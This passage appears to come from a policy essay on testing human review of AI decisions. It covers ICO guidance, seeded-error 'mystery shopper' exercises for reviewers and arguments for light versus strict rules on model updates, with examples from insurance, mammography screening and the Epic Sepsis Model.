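The ICO comes closest to asking for a test of the review. Under its guidance on AI and data protection, a decision counts as solely automated unless reviewers actively check the AI's recommendation, weigh it against all the available information, and have the authority and competence to reject it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put the idea into UK law, where the standard is "meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

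The ICO also advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject the AI's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree and the organisation can't show that they really assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. The agreement rate has the same weakness as the override rate, though, because it depends on the model's performance as well as the reviewers'.

The ICO has suggested "mystery shopper" exercises, which would provide better evidence. They test reviewers with seeded errors, which are deliberately misleading cases that reviewers ought to reject. An insurer that ran such an exercise after each major model change could show that its handlers still assess the claims. The ICO doesn't set a pass mark or tie the exercise to a model change, so an organisation could still rely on results from an exercise run on a model it no longer uses.

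### Light rules or strict ones

The main argument for light rules is that delaying a better model also does harm. In the Norwegian mammograms, the newer version of Transpara would probably have helped radiologists find several more cancers under one reading rule. A screening programme that spent an extra year on tests would have gone without that gain. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber speaks for business, but it says the framework could be too lax as well as too strict, and it wants clinicians' oversight to be central to the design. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

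A rule requiring a full test for every new version would cover trivial updates but miss prompt changes that did more damage. Fixed triggers also become outdated quickly, and bank regulators can argue that detailed advice on AI agents written in April 2026 would already need revision. Small organisations would find a full test hardest to afford, and might keep an old model for as long as the provider allowed.

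One argument for stricter rules is that an insurer will test too little if it compares the cost of a test only with its own losses and customers bear part of the harm. Voluntary testing has also failed before, as when hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently.

A more specific argument is that organisations get credit for human review without showing that it works. UK and EU data protection law treat a decision differently if a person is involved, and Narayanan and Nagaraj's risk score puts any agent with full human approval in the lowest tier. If review earns an organisation lighter duties, it seems reasonable to ask for evidence that the review still works with the current model. A narrow rule could let the organisation update as often as it liked, but require a recent measurement of the review's catch rate and a written list of the changes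 that would require a new one.

This would be difficult for a small insurer, which may not have enough claims to measure its catch rate reliably. Several insurers using the same software could pool their planted errors, though each would still have to test its own handlers. A required pass mark would also tempt organisations to plant errors that are easy to spot. US airport screeners did worse in tests run by an outside contractor than in local ones. A regulator that relied on catch rates would therefore need independent testers to run at least some of the tests.
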